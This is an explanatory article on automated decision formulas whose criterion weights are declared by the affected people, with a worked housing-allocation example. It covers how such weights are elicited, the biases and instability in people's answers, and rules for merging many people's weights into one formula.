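# Letting affected people set the weights in an automated decision formula

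## What is a decision formula with declared weights?

A decision formula is a fixed rule for ranking people or options by numbers. Public bodies use such rules to order housing lists, compare bids for contracts and assess staff. The most common kind rates each case on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The weights usually come from experts or from machine learning on past data, according to *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019), a computer science paper on fair ranking. Declared weights come instead from the affected people, meaning those whose lives the decision changes, whether or not the formula scores them. Each person states the full set of weights they want the formula to use. "Stakeholders" is a broader term that also includes staff and funders.

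### The formula

For a case rated on n criteria, the total score is

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, or S = Σ (weight × rating).

Each rating r runs from 0 to 100 and the weights w sum to 100%, so S also falls between 0 and 100. The same expression appears as the "linear additive model" in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written to help British officials choose between options when objectives conflict.

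A weight in a decision formula is a rate of exchange between criteria, although it is natural to read it as a statement of how important a criterion is. With weights of 40 and 20 out of 100, a point on the first criterion adds 0.4 to the total and a point on the second adds 0.2, so one point on the first counts as much as two on the second. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a statistical study of league tables and national indices, treats the ratio of two weights as the amount by which one rating must rise to offset a unit fall in another. Decision analysts usually call this a value trade-off, which *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs* (2002) defines as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another.

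The exchange is between rating points, so its meaning depends on what a rating of 0 or 100 stands for. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK Treasury's appraisal manual, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

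Adding up also commits everyone to the view that a high rating on one criterion can always make up for a low rating on another, and that the rate of exchange between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), an earlier British manual, uses a restaurant meal to illustrate how preferences can depend on one another. Most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine may well depend on the dish. Similarly, if someone thinks waiting time should count only among applicants in serious need, no set of weights can express that view, because the importance they give to waiting time depends on need.

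The theory dates from the 1970s. Morton and Fasolo's *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* cites Fishburn (1970) and Keeney and Raiffa (1976) as its earliest sources for the conditions under which adding is valid. Multi-attribute decision analysis, the practice that grew from this theory, mostly served managers and officials. The Government Analysis Function still says it is often appropriate to limit weighting to people with a strategic perspective, and the 2009 manual usually leaves the final figure to the decision-maker or to a few participants, often the most senior. Participatory algorithm design, in which the people subject to an algorithm help build it, took shape from about 2018. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), one of its best-known projects, places it in a tradition that began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, when designers involved workers in planning their own jobs.

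### A housing list with three applicants

Suppose a housing office has one flat to let and three applicants, whom it rates on need, waiting time and local ties.

| Applicant | Need | Waiting time | Local ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Three groups declare weights: residents of a homeless shelter (A), applicants who have waited a long time (B) and residents of the neighbourhood where the flat is (C). Many in group C are not applicants, but they will live near whoever gets the flat.

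| Group | Weights (need, waiting, ties) | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shelter residents | 70, 20, 10 | 74.5 | 49 | 54 | X, Z, Y |
| B, long-waiting applicants | 20, 70, 10 | 42 | 74 | 54 | Y, Z, X |
| C, neighbourhood residents | 30, 20, 50 | 44.5 | 45 | 70 | Z, Y, X |

Group A's total for X is 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.10 × 20 = 66.5 + 6 + 2 = 74.5. Group A weights a point of need 3.5 times as heavily as a point of waiting time, and group B does the reverse. The groups agree on every rating but get different winners because their weights differ.

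People sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on the weights, so the 2009 manual advises analysts who cannot get a consensus to carry two or more sets of weights forward in parallel. On the housing list, this would not settle who comes first, but it would show that nobody's weights put Z last.

In real data, the choice of weights can change the results a lot or a little. *Assessment and Decision-Making in Universities* (Semenets, Terziyan and colleagues, 2021) describes the National University of Radio Electronics in Kharkiv, Ukraine, where both the administration and the staff publish weights for academic achievements. In a sample of 30 staff and four kinds of achievement, one person's share of the group's total output ranged from 6.46% to 20.95%, depending on whose weights were used. The share of the person who scored highest under the administration's weights varied much less, from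 9.58% to 13.24%. A ranking based on the average of the staff's assessments differed from the administration's by only 16 places in total, compared with 450 for a complete reversal. Weights matter most when the cases have opposed strengths. The three housing applicants were designed that way, but several people in the university sample were weak in all four kinds of achievement, so no choice of weights could have raised them far.

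### Three things "people set their own weights" can mean

The phrase covers three designs, and a promise made under one of them can sound like a promise of another.

In a *merged formula*, the office combines all the declarations into one set of weights, for example by averaging them, and scores everybody with it. Any applicant can look up the formula. Each person's influence on it may be tiny. If the office averages the weights declared by a thousand people, no one person can move any weight by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

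With *voting formulas*, the declarations stay separate. Each person's formula scores every case, and a rule combines the resulting lists into one. Lee and colleagues built a system of this type with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers take donated food to organisations that can use it. Each participant made a computational model of their views on who should receive donations. For each decision, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a rule that gives points for rank positions combined the rankings. Semenets and colleagues similarly combine assessments, but use scores rather than rankings. They compute a square table in which each row holds one employee's assessment of all the others, rescale each row to sum to 100%, and average each column.

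Because the formula only multiplies and adds, averaging everyone's raw scores for a case gives the same score as averaging their weights first. Voting with separate formulas can therefore give different results from using one merged formula only if the votes are rankings or rescaled scores.

In *own-weights scoring*, the office scores each person's case with the weights that person declared. If X lives in the shelter, Y belongs to the long-waiting group and Z to the neighbourhood, then X scores 74.5, Y 74 and Z 70, and the office compares three totals from three different formulas. In the Kharkiv table, such self-scores lie along the diagonal. Semenets et al. compare each one with the average score given by the person's colleagues, and treat the gap as a sign of modesty or overconfidence.

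### When people declare, and who can see it

In any of these designs, people can declare the weights before or after the cases are known. Under the European Union rule quoted in the European Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* (2016), a public buyer choosing the most economically advantageous bid must state the relative weighting of its criteria in advance, in the contract notice or contract documents. Where weighting is not possible, it must list the criteria in descending order of importance. The buyer sets these weights, not the people who will use the road or the school. Semenets and colleagues also want the value systems published before the assessment period begins. In the 2009 manual's running example, a family choosing a toaster divides 100 points among six criteria after narrowing the options to seven. The father wants to give evenness of toasting a high weight until his daughter points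 out that all seven toast evenly enough.

Only people who have seen the cases can make the daughter's argument. People who declare weights in advance need scales with fixed ends, so that they know what a rating point will mean. If the office instead gave 100 to the neediest applicant on each new list and 0 to the least needy, a point of need would mean something different on each list, even though the declared weights stayed the same.

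An office can choose whether to publish the weights each person declares. The Kharkiv procedure makes each employee's weights public. An office could instead keep them confidential, like ballots, and publish only the resulting formula. Applicants would then know how the office will score them, but not which weights each person declared.

### What the weights leave to others

People who set the weights don't fully control the formula, because somebody else may still choose the criteria. Suppose the housing office leaves out local ties. Group C can then divide its 100 points only between need and waiting time. If it keeps them in their original ratio of three to two, the weights become 60 and 40. The scores are then X 69, Y 60 and Z 50, so Z, the neighbourhood's first choice, finishes last under the neighbourhood's own weights.

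Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise this problem in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, which discusses school places in San Francisco, where families ranked schools and an algorithm matched children to them. They suggest that families might assign weights to features such as distance from home or language programmes, but add that the community would have to deliberate about which features to offer. Some demands cannot be expressed as weights. For example, a council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, but weights can only compare the schools that already exist.

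Some evidence suggests that people want to help choose the criteria when they can. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants could draw on eight ready-made measures of fair outcomes, and they produced 47 criteria for judging whether an AI system was fair. Only 15 of the 47 used a ready-made measure unchanged. Another 18 concerned the fairness of the procedure, which none of the eight measures covered. The result is suggestive at most, because the group was small and the criteria were tests for auditing a system rather than entries in a scoring formula.

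Choosing how to measure each factor is the least visible of these powers and perhaps the largest. Suppose the office rates every wait of more than two years at 100, and all three applicants have waited longer than that. Group B put 70% of the weight on waiting time, so each applicant now gets the same 70 points for it. Under B's weights, which have not changed, X comes first with 91, Z second with 89, and Y, whom the group meant to favour, last with 81.

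Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for about 78% of the variation in the total. The dean can rescale the scores so that all three have the same variance, but if teaching and administration are strongly correlated (0.7 in their example), each is still nearly three times as closely tied to the total as publications are. The Kharkiv formula seems to have the same problem, since it multiplies weights by raw counts. In the published sample, the citation index reaches 25, while no one has supervised more than two higher doctorates in the period, so equal weights would not give the two measures equal influence on the total.

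The law on public contracts allows buyers some of this freedom. According to Eubelius' *no general obligation to notify the evaluation method for tenders in advance*, a law firm's note on the European court's ruling, a buyer may use an unpublished rating scale, provided that the scale does not alter the published criteria and their weights. That condition protects the weights on paper, but whether it protects their effect depends on how closely anyone examines the scale. Lay people do seem to care about this level of detail. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people without AI expertise judge an AI system's outcomes, participants wanted to customise the measures themselves, sometimes by combining parts of several into a new one.

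Finally, someone decides who may declare weights. Lee and colleagues invited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's own employees, so the participants included both people who run or supply the service and people who depend on it. At Kharkiv, the administration and staff have weights but the students do not, although the ranking can affect who gets promoted to teach them. On the housing list, only group C, the people who already have homes in the neighbourhood, puts Z first. If the office decides that they are not affected by who moves in, no group that declares weights will put Z first.

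## How are a person's weights found out, and how much do errors matter?

In the housing list example, group A's weights of 70, 20 and 10 were given. A real office would have to get such numbers from people who may never have considered how many points of need a long wait is worth. Decision analysts have several ways of asking, and the same person can give different weights under different methods. Whoever picks the method therefore has some influence over the formula, even if the affected people supply every number in it.

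### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is direct point allocation, in which the office gives someone 100 points to divide among the criteria. It takes a minute, and people can see what they are declaring. But they tend to report how important each criterion is in general, rather than how much of one they would trade for another. An office can help by showing people how their weights affect the results. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers and gave them a screen on which they could change the weight of each feature and see the order of the cases change. Those weights were used to measure how similar two cases were, rather than to decide who should come first, but the same kind of screen would work for a housing score.

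In swing weighting, people compare the value of moving each criterion from the bottom of its scale to the top. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (Kornyshova, Deneckère and Salinesi, 2009), a paper on choosing software development methods, describes it as identifying the criteria to improve first. For the housing list, an interviewer would describe an applicant rated 0 on everything and ask which one rating the person would raise to 100. Someone who has waited a long time might choose waiting time, and that swing gets 100 points. The interviewer then asks how much the same swing would be worth in the other criteria, and the person answers 30 for need and 15 for local ties. Scaled to total 100, these points give weights of 69 for waiting time, 21 for need and 10 for local ties, which is very nearly what group B declared. The method only works if the person knows what 0 and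 100 stand for, and the daughter in the toaster example was in effect correcting the swing her father had in mind.

Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) in the 1970s, and the US transplant network has used it in surveys. A person compares two criteria at a time and states how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose a shelter resident says need is 3 times as important as waiting and 5 times as important as ties, and waiting is twice as important as ties. The analyst enters these numbers in a square table, with their reciprocals on the other side of the diagonal.

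| | Need | Waiting time | Local ties | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 65 |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 23 |
| Local ties | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the first row gives ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47. The three rows' means add up to 3.80, so the first weight is 2.47 / 3.80, or 65%. With these weights, X scores 71, Z 55 and Y 50, the same order as group A's.

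Two comparisons are enough to set weights for three criteria, so the third is a check on the others. If need counts 3 times as much as waiting, and waiting twice as much as ties, then need should count 6 times as much as ties, but the resident said 5. AHP measures the mismatch with λ, the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. Here λ is 3.004. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or about 0.002. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for tables of three criteria filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept a ratio of up to 0.10. If the resident had instead said that ties count twice as much as waiting, with the other two answers unchanged, the ratio would have been 0.14 and the analyst would have asked the resident to reconsider. A low ratio shows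 only that the answers agree with one another, so someone who misunderstood the rating scale could still get a ratio of zero.

In the fourth method nobody has to name a weight. The analyst shows a person pairs of cases, records which they choose and works out the weights that best explain the choices. The usual tool is a random utility model, which treats each choice as a comparison of two weighted totals plus some random error. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, use its best-known version, the Bradley–Terry model, to study how people would allocate kidneys. For X and Z on the housing list it reads

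ln [P(choose X) / P(choose Z)] = Σ βᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ),

where xᵢ and zᵢ are the two applicants' ratings on criterion i. A computer searches for the values of β that make the recorded answers most probable, and dividing each β by their sum turns them into weights.

If the estimates are 0.07 for need, 0.02 for waiting and 0.01 for ties, the weights are 70, 20 and 10. The right-hand side for X against Z is then 2.05, so the person would choose X about 89% of the time. Halving all three estimates leaves the weights the same but lowers the probability to 74%. The weights therefore depend only on the ratios between the βs, while the overall size of the βs reflects how consistently the person chooses. The model also implies that the person's choices will vary when two scores are close. With the original estimates, the person would choose Y, who scores 49, over Z, who scores 54, about 38% of the time.

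Analysts can also estimate weights from ratings instead of choices, as Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) did in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*. Each participant saw ten donor kidneys, each with ten possible recipients, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly a computer program had predicted whether surgeons would accept the match. From 75 people's answers, the researchers estimated a single set of weights over several definitions of fairness, which represented the group rather than any one person. Analysts can save people time by choosing each new pair based on earlier answers. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well that works depends on whether the analyst's assumptions about the person's preferences are right. An office can also use more than one method. At the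 food charity 412 Food Rescue, participants compared a model they had specified themselves with one learned from their choices.

### How the question shapes the weights

Weights have to change when the rating scale does. Suppose the office's waiting scale runs from nothing to ten years, and it decides that five years should already earn 100. Each rating point now stands for half as much waiting as before. Someone who held group B's weights of 20, 70 and 10 should therefore halve the 70 relative to the others, giving new weights of about 31, 54 and 15. In experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjust their weights in the right direction but not far enough. This happened both when people stated ratios between criteria directly and when their weights were estimated by regression,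 but the shortfall was larger with direct ratios. Point allocation and AHP are exposed to this error because their questions don't mention the scale. Swing weighting does mention it, but people may still overlook it.

The weights people give also depend on how the office divides up the criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the parts of a value tree, a diagram that breaks broad objectives into narrower ones. The tree always had three objectives, but it split them into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that were shown in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options. A housing office that replaced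 "local ties" with "family nearby" and "work nearby" could therefore expect ties to gain weight even if nobody's view of their importance had changed.

One explanation is that people start from an even division and adjust it too little. An even division of 100 points gives local ties about 33 points if they are one of three headings, but 50 if they are two of four. Jacobi and Hobbs build on this explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), modeling the starting point and the adjustment separately so that an analyst can correct the weights.

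The splitting effect may be less uniform than this suggests. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) re-examined data from earlier experiments and argued that averages across a large group don't show that individuals have the bias, partly because average weights drift towards even weights anyway. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. It also suggests, more broadly, that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the criteria and only partly how strongly they feel. If so, someone may declare 50, 30 and 20 simply because need comes first, waiting second and ties third. These are good reasons not to correct each person's weights by a standard amount. They are less reassuring for an office that plans a merged formula, because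 it would score applicants with the average weights, and a bias in those would affect the scores even if individuals don't have it.

### Asking the same person twice

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's choices are stable enough to measure. They showed participants pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which should get the only kidney, with 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs in a new layout, so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of the two experiments, which had 52 people in the analysis, answers on three easy pairs matched the person's own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three contested pairs, answers differed from the usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

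Haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the wavering, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Their choices were less stable when the two patients' scores, calculated from the person's own estimated weights, were closer together (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap in score and stability), as one would expect under a random utility model. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the method, because close pairs reveal the most about someone's weights. An answer to an easy pair is compatible with almost any weights.

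They also fitted a separate model to each session. Linear models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. This gap is probably understated, because each model in the second comparison drew on all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. Session models agreed on only 89% even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, so a good part of the apparent drift between a person's sessions comes from estimating weights from 60 answers.

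Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. They found that answers to repeated pairs changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Answers and fitted models were both fairly stable for 147 participants, and neither was stable for another 153. Models trained on each person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. Some of the steadier participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired or making up their minds, and it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone. An office that wants to use the later weights if people were making up their minds, and the earlier ones if they were getting tired, would have to ask them why they changed.

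Participants in both studies chose between imaginary patients and had no stake in the result. Someone who has spent six years on a housing list may well have firmer views about waiting time.

### Whether people decide by adding

People may not have fixed weights, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do and that the difficulty lies in measuring them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about similar kidney choices and asked them to reason aloud. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. Some cared whether a patient had children but not how many. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter, and another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one because the patients were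 otherwise more alike. A formula with fixed weights can reproduce these judgments only if the office first changes the rating scales (for instance, to record whether a patient has children rather than how many) or adds criteria for combinations of features.

Yet when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, participants rated assigning weights and adding them up highly, and many picked it as the closest to what they did. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but not how much more. This could mean that people endorse weighted adding as a policy even though they don't quite practise it, and the researchers did notice participants confusing their own strategy with the one they would recommend. That would matter for an office because it is asking people what rule it should follow and doesn't need to simulate their thinking.

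Two studies asked lay people to judge the fairness of a credit-rating system. In *I think this is fair*, 26 participants first ranked the features on which they wanted the system to be fair, then chose a fairness measure for each and a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. At the end, ten of them changed their priorities. Most of the changes were small. Seven people moved a single feature within their top three, and one replaced credit history with age. Working through the consequences seems to refine people's priorities more than it overturns them, which gives mild support for asking for weights at the end of such a session rather than the beginning. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* gives less support for adding up weighted scores. Its software let participants combine several measures by giving each a weight, or by requiring all of them or any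 one of them to hold. Participants built eight combined criteria, and all eight required every part to hold. They did not want a good result on one measure to make up for a bad result on another, as a weighted sum allows. However, they were setting conditions that a system must meet, and people might accept trade-offs more readily when only one applicant can have the flat.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) identifies a deeper problem with learning from choices. Some priorities concern the rule as a whole. A neighbourhood resident might want about half the flats in the area to go to people with local ties, in which case whether Z should beat X depends on who got the previous flats. A question about X and Z alone forces the resident to ignore that priority, and Flanigan and Si prove that the most strongly global priorities can't be recovered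 from any number of such answers. They also worry about people who can't settle a conflict between two of their own priorities. If the analyst insists on an answer, the person may pick at random or always fall back on one criterion, and the model will record either habit as a weight. In their simulations, letting people report that they couldn't decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because indecision is evidence that a pair is close.

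Another option is not to elicit weights at all. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked 43 people whether one individual should be treated at least as well as another, whether the two should be treated alike, or neither. They used the answers as constraints on a model that predicts reoffending. They made no assumptions about how the answers related to one another, and the answers varied a great deal from person to person. However, nobody can publish the result as three numbers that an applicant can check.

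### When errors in the weights change the result

Well-known research suggests that many errors in the weights may not matter much. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) compares expert judgments with simple sums whose weights were not fitted to the data. One example involved predicting how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, while an equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, earlier grades and the quality of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48. Howard Wainer's *Estimating coefficients in linear models: It don't make no nevermind* (1976) argues mathematically that replacing the best weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, provided that all the predictors have the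 same spread and relate to the outcome in the same direction.

Both works are about prediction, where the truth eventually comes in and one can check the weights against it. Nothing plays that role for a housing list, since there is no later fact about who deserved the flat. What does carry over is the reason for the result, which is that two weighted sums of the same ratings tend to agree when the ratings rise and fall together. Take two sets of weights, w and v, each adding up to 1, and suppose that all the criteria have the same spread and that every pair of them has the same correlation ρ. The correlation between the two sets of total scores is then

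[ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢvᵢ] / √{[ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wᵢ²] × [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ vᵢ²]}.

As ρ approaches 1, the terms containing the weights vanish and the expression approaches 1. For the housing groups, the expression gives these values.

| Correlation between criteria | A's scores with B's | A's scores with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

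Groups A and B have nearly opposite priorities, yet their scores would be almost interchangeable in the top row. The same can happen in a short list. Suppose applicant P is rated 85 on need, 70 on waiting and 70 on ties; Q is rated 60, 75 and 50; and R is rated 30, 40 and 55. Group A's weights give P, Q and R scores of 80.5, 62 and 34.5, group B's give 73, 69.5 and 39.5, and group C's give 74.5, 58 and 44.5. All three sets of weights rank the applicants P, Q, R, although Q has waited longer than P and R has stronger ties than Q. An office with lists like this could skip careful elicitation of weights.

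X, Y and Z are the opposite case, since every pair of criteria is negatively correlated across them. If the weights on waiting and ties stay in group A's ratio of two to one and only the weight on need changes, X comes first when need gets more than about 45%, Z when it gets between 40% and 45%, and Y when it gets less than 40%. An ordinary error won't change the winner for a shelter resident whose true weight on need is 70%, but an error of three or four points in either direction will for someone whose considered view is 43%.

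Equal weights also favour one candidate here. They give X 48, Y 53 and Z 63, so an office that took Dawes's finding as permission to skip the weighting would give the flat to Z, group C's candidate. People who start from an even division and adjust too little can lead to the same result. If a shelter resident moves only 40% of the way from equal weights to 70, 20 and 10, they will declare 48, 28 and 24, and Z will beat X by 59.6 to 58.8. Averaging many declarations largely cancels out random wavering, but not an error that pulls everybody towards equal weights.

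Even when the criteria agree well and two sets of scores are highly correlated, the choice of weights can change who gets a home. In the top row of the table, A's and B's scores correlate at 0.94. If the scores follow a bell curve and the office can house one applicant in ten, about 23% of the people housed under A's weights would miss out under B's. Most of them would be near the cutoff, where the criteria always conflict to some extent, however well they agree elsewhere. If two applicants have the same total but one scores higher on one criterion, the other must score higher on another, so changing the weights can separate them. An office can find out whom this affects by shifting the weights by the size of error it thinks likely, scoring the list again and seeing who crosses the cutoff.

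## How can many people's weights be combined into one formula?

People's weights differ even when measured perfectly, so the office needs a rule for combining them into one formula or one ranking. Several sensible rules exist, and on the housing list, the choice of rule changes who gets the flat. The table below counts the three groups equally, although an office could give some groups more influence.

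| Rule | Need, waiting, ties | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40, 36.7, 23.3 | 53.7 | 56 | 59.3 | Z |
| Median, rescaled | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 60.8 | 55 | 56.7 | X |
| Smallest largest disagreement | 40, 40, 20 | 54 | 58 | 58 | Y and Z tie |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 42.3, 36.9, 20.8 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 58.3 | Z |

### Merging the weights

The mean is the simplest rule. For need, it gives (70 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 40. The averaged weights always add up to 100 because the weights in each declaration do.

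The median takes the middle weight on each criterion, which gives 30, 20 and 10. These add up to only 60, so the office has to add another 40 points. If it scales the weights up in proportion, the flat goes to X, the last choice of two of the three groups. If it adds 13.3 points to each weight instead, Z gets the flat. The usual argument for a median is that extreme answers can't move it much. The middle weight for local ties stays at 10 whether group C asks for 50 or 90. But this also limits the influence of C's 50, which is a sincere view and not a mistake.

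A third rule minimises the largest gap between the weight a group declared and the weight in the final formula. Under the mean, the largest gap is on waiting time, which group B weighted at 70 and the formula weights at 36.7. The three groups' highest weights are 70, 70 and 50. These total 190, but the formula's weights must total 100, so at least one group must fall 30 or more points short. Weights of 40, 40 and 20 leave every group 30 points short on its main criterion. Group B gains most from the change, and its favourite, Y, now ties with Z.

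Analysts who use AHP usually combine people's answers with the geometric mean, because the answers are ratios. If one person thinks need counts three times as much as waiting and another thinks it counts a third as much, the geometric mean of 3 and 1/3 is 1, so need and waiting count equally. The ordinary average is 1.67, which would favour need even though the two answers are equally strong in opposite directions. With the geometric mean, however, one person who gives a criterion a weight of 0 removes it from the formula, no matter how many others want it.

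Rescaling also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose two people weight three criteria 70, 20, 10 and 10, 20, 70. Both give waiting time, the second criterion, a weight of 20, but the rescaled geometric mean gives it 27.4. Suppose also that one applicant is rated 60, 20 and 60 on these criteria and another is rated 40, 80 and 40. Both people score the first applicant higher, by 52 to 48, yet the merged formula puts the second ahead by 51 to 49. With four or more criteria, the rescaled median can also reverse a ranking that everyone agrees on. The arithmetic mean never does, because its score for an applicant is the average of everyone's scores for that applicant.

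*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes a deeper argument for the mean from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If each person's utility is a weighted score, that sum is also a weighted score, and its weights are the average of everyone's. The argument requires one person's utility points to be comparable with another's. Declared weights are comparable only by convention, since the office gives everyone 100 points however much they care about the list.

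### Minimising the distance to everyone's weights

The mean, the median and the rule for the largest disagreement are versions of one method, which chooses the weights closest to all the declarations. The distance it minimises is

[Σᵢ sᵢ Σⱼ |dᵢⱼ − wⱼ|ᵖ]^(1/p),

where dᵢⱼ is the weight that person i declared for criterion j, wⱼ is the weight in the merged formula and sᵢ is how much person i counts. Mathematicians know this as an ℓp distance. The number p, which is at least 1, controls how much large disagreements matter. At p = 1, a gap of 30 points counts as much as three gaps of 10, and the best weights are the medians. At p = 2 it counts as much as nine gaps of 10, and the best weights are the means. As p grows, the largest gap matters more and more, until at p = ∞ nothing else does.

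Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) used this method to merge moral values in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. They describe p = 1 as utilitarian, the best result for the majority, and p = ∞ as egalitarian, the best result for the worst-off dissenter. The utilitarian label is open to question, because Harsanyi's theorem, the classic defence of utilitarianism, leads to the mean, which is p = 2. The two accounts differ over what a person loses. In Harsanyi's, people care about the scores of the options, while the p = 1 rule treats every point of distance between the published weights and a person's own as an equal loss.

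At p = 1 the method may also fail to produce a single set of weights. If the weights must add up to 100, the office has to distribute the 40 points that the medians leave over, and on the housing list most ways of doing so are equally good. The total disagreement is 180 points whether all 40 go to need, to waiting or to ties. Giving them to need produces A's weights, and X wins. Giving them to waiting produces 30, 60 and 10, and Y wins. Giving them to ties produces C's weights, and Z wins.

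Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large opinion survey. They set each country's weight on "religiosity" to the share of its citizens who consider religion important, and gave the remaining weight to "permissiveness". *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to more values of p. The merged weights on religiosity, in percent, were as follows:

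| How countries count | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50.4 | 53.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| By population | 44.4 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 58.0 |

When countries count in proportion to their population, permissiveness leads at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity leads from p = 3 upwards. At p = ∞ the two rows are the same, because population no longer affects the result. The figure of 58 is the midpoint between the lowest answer, Czechia's 22, and the highest, Georgia's 94, and the other 32 countries could give any answers between those two without changing it. The data were meant only to illustrate the method, and treating a country's divided opinion as a single declaration is a strong simplification.

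The 2024 study added 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, who had each divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. The researchers used these answers to estimate how each resident ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and protecting the landscape. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness came first with an average position of 2.14 and landscape second with 2.53. At p = ∞, all five values tied in third place, which gives the municipality no guidance. Compared with p = 1, the tie protected dissenters by reducing the largest disagreement by a third, from 3 places to 2, while raising the average disagreement by only 8%.

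The researchers also merged the residents' views on which values were relevant to which policies, and p = 1 was just as unhelpful here. No more than 45% of residents considered any given value relevant to any given policy, so the majority answer was that no value was relevant to any policy. At p = ∞ every entry was one half, and only the intermediate settings of p preserved what residents had said.

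Combining the weights is computationally practical. At p = 2, a spreadsheet can calculate the averages. At p = 1 and p = ∞, the problem can be solved with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. For other values, Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that solves a series of weighted least-squares problems and is guaranteed to converge. The larger of the two problems for the 34 countries had 272 equations and eight unknowns.

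### Objections to a single closest formula

Choosing p is difficult because the same value can favour the majority in one exercise and dissenters in another. The value at which the merged result lies halfway between the two extremes was about 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. Abia Alonso, Serramia (who helped to design the original method) and Alonso (2025) make this criticism in *Finding Our Moral Values*. They also object that the method needs more data about citizens than governments usually have, and that weights close to the ones people declared may not lead to decisions close to those they would have made. They propose choosing the weights whose decisions differ least from the ones each person's own weights would produce, a principle they call minimal decision divergence.

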